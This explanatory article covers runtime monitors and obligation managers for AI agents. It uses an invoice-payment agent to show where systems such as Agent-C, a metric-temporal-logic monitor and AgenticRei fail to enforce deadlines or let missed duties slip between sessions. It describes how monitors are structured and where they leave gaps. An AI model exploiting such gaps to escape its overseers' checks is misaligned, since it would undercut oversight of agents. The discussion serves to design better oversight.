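Suppose the bank's systems are down until 5 January. When that day begins, the monitor has no evidence of whether the payment was made, so it should report that the deadline has passed and the payment is unconfirmed. If a bank statement later shows that the money arrived on 30 December, the monitor withdraws the alert and records that date as the payment date. The record therefore needs both the date of payment and the date the company learned of it.

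### What blocking can do

With complete bank data, a monitor can detect a missed deadline as soon as it passes, which for invoice 61 is midnight at the end of 4 January. By then it is too late to prevent the violation. Many monitors check each tool call before it takes effect and block those that would break a rule. This works well for a rule like "never pay without approval". But an agent that fails to pay an invoice may make no tool call, so the monitor has nothing to block.

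Agent-C, the system Kamath and colleagues published in December 2025, checks each tool call as the model generates it. A solver works out whether the calls so far, together with the proposed one, could still be part of a run that follows every rule. If not, Agent-C rejects the call and has the model produce another.

The "temporal constraints" in the paper's title concern the order of calls. Agent-C numbers the calls, and "time" in its rules means a position in that sequence. Its language has terms for "before", "after" and "in sequence", but no operator for hours or dates. A duty to pay invoices could look like this:

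```
After(receive(invoice = i), True, pay(invoice = j), i == j)
```

This rule requires a payment at some point after each invoice arrives. A payment two calls later satisfies it, and so does one three months later if the same run is still going.

The rule wrongly makes the end of the session the effective deadline. When the model tries to end its session, Agent-C marks the session as having ended in error if any required calls are missing, but it doesn't make those calls. Suppose the accounts agent starts a new session with a new list of calls each morning. If the agent reads invoice 61 on 7 December and stops without paying, Agent-C reports an error four weeks before the payment deadline. On 8 December the new list doesn't contain the invoice's arrival, so the rule no longer requires a payment.

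Agent-C can take clock time into account through a state check, a function that a tool's developer writes to look up a fact just before a call. A developer could write one that returns whether today is on or before 4 January, and Agent-C could then reject any payment after that date. This would suit a permission that expires, such as a customer's right to return goods. For an unpaid invoice, it would make things worse by blocking a payment that the company still has to make on 5 January.

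Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 simulated customer service tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. The table shows two of the models.

| Model and setting | Followed the rules, without and with Agent-C | Followed the rules and completed the task, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93% and 100% | 77% and 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% and 100% | 42% and 44% |
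| GPT-5, shop | 92% and 100% | 71% and 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% and 100% | 38% and 43% |

These are strong results for preventing forbidden actions, but perfect compliance with rules of this kind doesn't show that an agent will do its job. With Agent-C, both models followed every airline rule and still failed to complete more than half of the tasks. The airline's instructions also fix the current time at 15:00 on 15 May 2024, so no deadline can approach while the agent works.

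Kekatos and colleagues do use clock time. Their monitor, published in October 2026, sits between the evacuation agent and its tools. It tries out each call on a copy of the simulated world and lets the call through only if the result breaks no rule. The rules cover where aircraft and data may go, what documents contain, and when things must happen. One requires that a flight for an urgent casualty leave within an hour of the casualty report:

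$$(\textit{launch}\land\textit{urgent})\rightarrow P_{[0,60]}\,\textit{casualty}$$

Here $P_{[0,60]}$ means "at some time in the past 60 minutes". The form of metric temporal logic used for the invoice rule applies the interval to the future instead.

The direction matters because the formula applies only when a launch occurs. If the casualty report arrives at 14:00, the monitor allows a launch at 14:50 and refuses one at 15:05, but if the agent never requests a launch, the formula is never false. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that none of their rules is an obligation about the future, and that they can't currently express a duty to get the casualty to a surgeon.

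As written, the rule also has two problems that would affect invoices. A casualty still needs help after 65 minutes, but the monitor blocks the flight, much as a payment system might reject a late payment. In a real deployment, a late launch should probably trigger an alert and go ahead. The second problem is that a repeated report can extend the deadline. If someone repeats the casualty report at 14:50, a launch at 15:30 satisfies the formula because it falls within an hour of the second report. A second copy of an invoice can shift a payment deadline in the same way.

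The monitor detected late launches reliably. In 400 generated scenarios for medical evacuation, some with launches just inside or outside the time limit, it missed no violation and rejected no legitimate run. Kekatos and colleagues also gave their timing rules to MonPoly, an existing monitoring program, which found violations at the same six of 32 points in the test runs as their own monitor. DejaVu, another such program, found only five. It missed the late launch because the version they used can't express time limits. A monitor that checks only the order of events can therefore approve a sequence whose only fault is its timing.

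A further experiment measured how blocking affects task completion. In 400 simulated missions, a simple scripted planner had to deliver a casualty's record to a medical facility. Without the monitor, it delivered every record but broke a rule in 77% of the missions. With the monitor, it broke no rules and delivered 85% of the records. It did not deliver the other 15% because it couldn't reach any facility that the rules allowed. Refusing those deliveries was correct, but the experiment shows that a monitor can report perfect compliance while tasks remain undone.

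Blocking can even cause a missed deadline. AgenticRei, the policy system that Joshi and colleagues published in June 2026, refuses an action whenever its policy engine fails or takes too long. This sensibly guards against forbidden payments, but an outage on 31 December would also stop the agent from paying invoice 61. Their example payment policy, as printed, permits payments only with treasury approval and refuses everything else by default, so it would also stop the agent from paying small routine invoices by itself. A warning should therefore go to somebody who can pay without using the agent's tools.

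### Getting the missing action done

If the agent doesn't act, the harness has to start it, another program has to act in its place, or a person has to step in. In 2013, van Riemsdijk and colleagues designed a mechanism that makes their search-and-rescue robots act. It triggers actions that the rules require, even when the robot's own plans don't include them, and blocks actions that the rules forbid.

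The mechanism uses rules about the current step and the next one. Once a robot has surveyed a room, the rules forbid it to leave and require it either to report or to enter a "waiting" state. The same choice applies at every later step. The robot therefore cannot leave before it reports, but it could stay in the room and wait forever.

A chain of numbered waiting states can express a deadline. If each step is a day and the company must pay by day 30, the rules could be

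$$
\begin{aligned}
\textit{received} &\Rightarrow \bigcirc(\textit{pay}\lor w_1)\\
w_k &\Rightarrow \bigcirc(\textit{pay}\lor w_{k+1}) \qquad \text{for } k=1,\dots,28\\
w_{29} &\Rightarrow \bigcirc\,\textit{pay}
\end{aligned}
$$

where the circle means "at the next step" and $w_k$ means that the agent is still waiting on day *k*. Each day the agent can pay or wait, until only payment is left on day 30. (Invoice 61 needs one more waiting state, because its deadline is day 31.)

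Two things make this mechanism hard to use for invoices. It has no clock, so something outside it has to make each step happen on the right day. The rules also require single actions, but paying an invoice involves getting approval, ordering the transfer and checking that it arrived. For this reason, van Riemsdijk and colleagues leave out duties to achieve a result. A company could work around the single-action limit by making "ask for approval by 24 December" a separate duty, followed by others for the later steps.

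AgenticRei keeps a list of duties instead. When the agent requests an action, the policy engine determines whether to permit it and whether doing so creates a duty. For example, an agent may install software on a company computer but must then notify the head of information security. AgenticRei adds the duty to the tool's reply, and a component called the obligation manager registers it with a deadline. If the agent doesn't perform the duty, the obligation manager alerts someone. Because the obligation manager is outside the model, the duty stays on record even if it is lost from the agent's conversation.

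This is the closest of the recent systems to what the invoice agent needs, but in the paper's examples a duty arises when the engine permits one of the agent's own actions, and the arrival of an invoice isn't one. If the company made the duty begin when the agent entered the invoice in the ledger, an agent that first ran on 7 December would start the 30 days three days late. The obligation manager would need to take the duty's start time from the mail server's log.

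The payments agent can have the opposite problem. AgenticRei registers the duty before the tool returns its result. If the bank then rejected the payment, the agent would apparently still have to report a transaction that never took place, unless something removed the duty.

The paper describes an alert for a duty that the agent hasn't discharged, but no earlier warning. For invoice 61, an alert at the deadline would come on 5 January. The company could get an earlier alert by registering a separate duty to request approval by 24 December. If the agent missed that date, the manager would alert the accounts department while it still had time to pay.

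Another program can pay in the agent's place once a person has approved the invoice. For example, the harness could respond to the approval by immediately scheduling a bank transfer for 29 December. The payment would go ahead even if the agent never ran again, and the agent would only need to cancel or change it if the supplier sent a correction. This is probably the safest arrangement for routine bills. It is less suitable when someone still has to decide something, such as whether the supplier delivered the right equipment. That person needs a warning that states why the payment is stuck and the latest time they can act.

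There is little evidence on whether any of these arrangements leads to more payments being made on time. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues analyze their mechanism mathematically. Joshi and colleagues report only that their prototype makes decisions in under 10 milliseconds. Kamath and colleagues, like Kekatos and colleagues, tested whether agents avoid forbidden actions and how many tasks they still complete. None of the four groups tested an agent that receives a duty in one session and has to perform it weeks later in another, or measured whether a warning reached someone early enough to help.

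A useful test could run the invoice agent through a simulated month with duplicate invoices, lost bank replies and days when the harness doesn't start. It would compare a version that has only the written rule with one that also has the record, the monitor and the warnings. It would mainly measure the share of invoices paid on time, the number paid twice, and the number paid late without an early warning.
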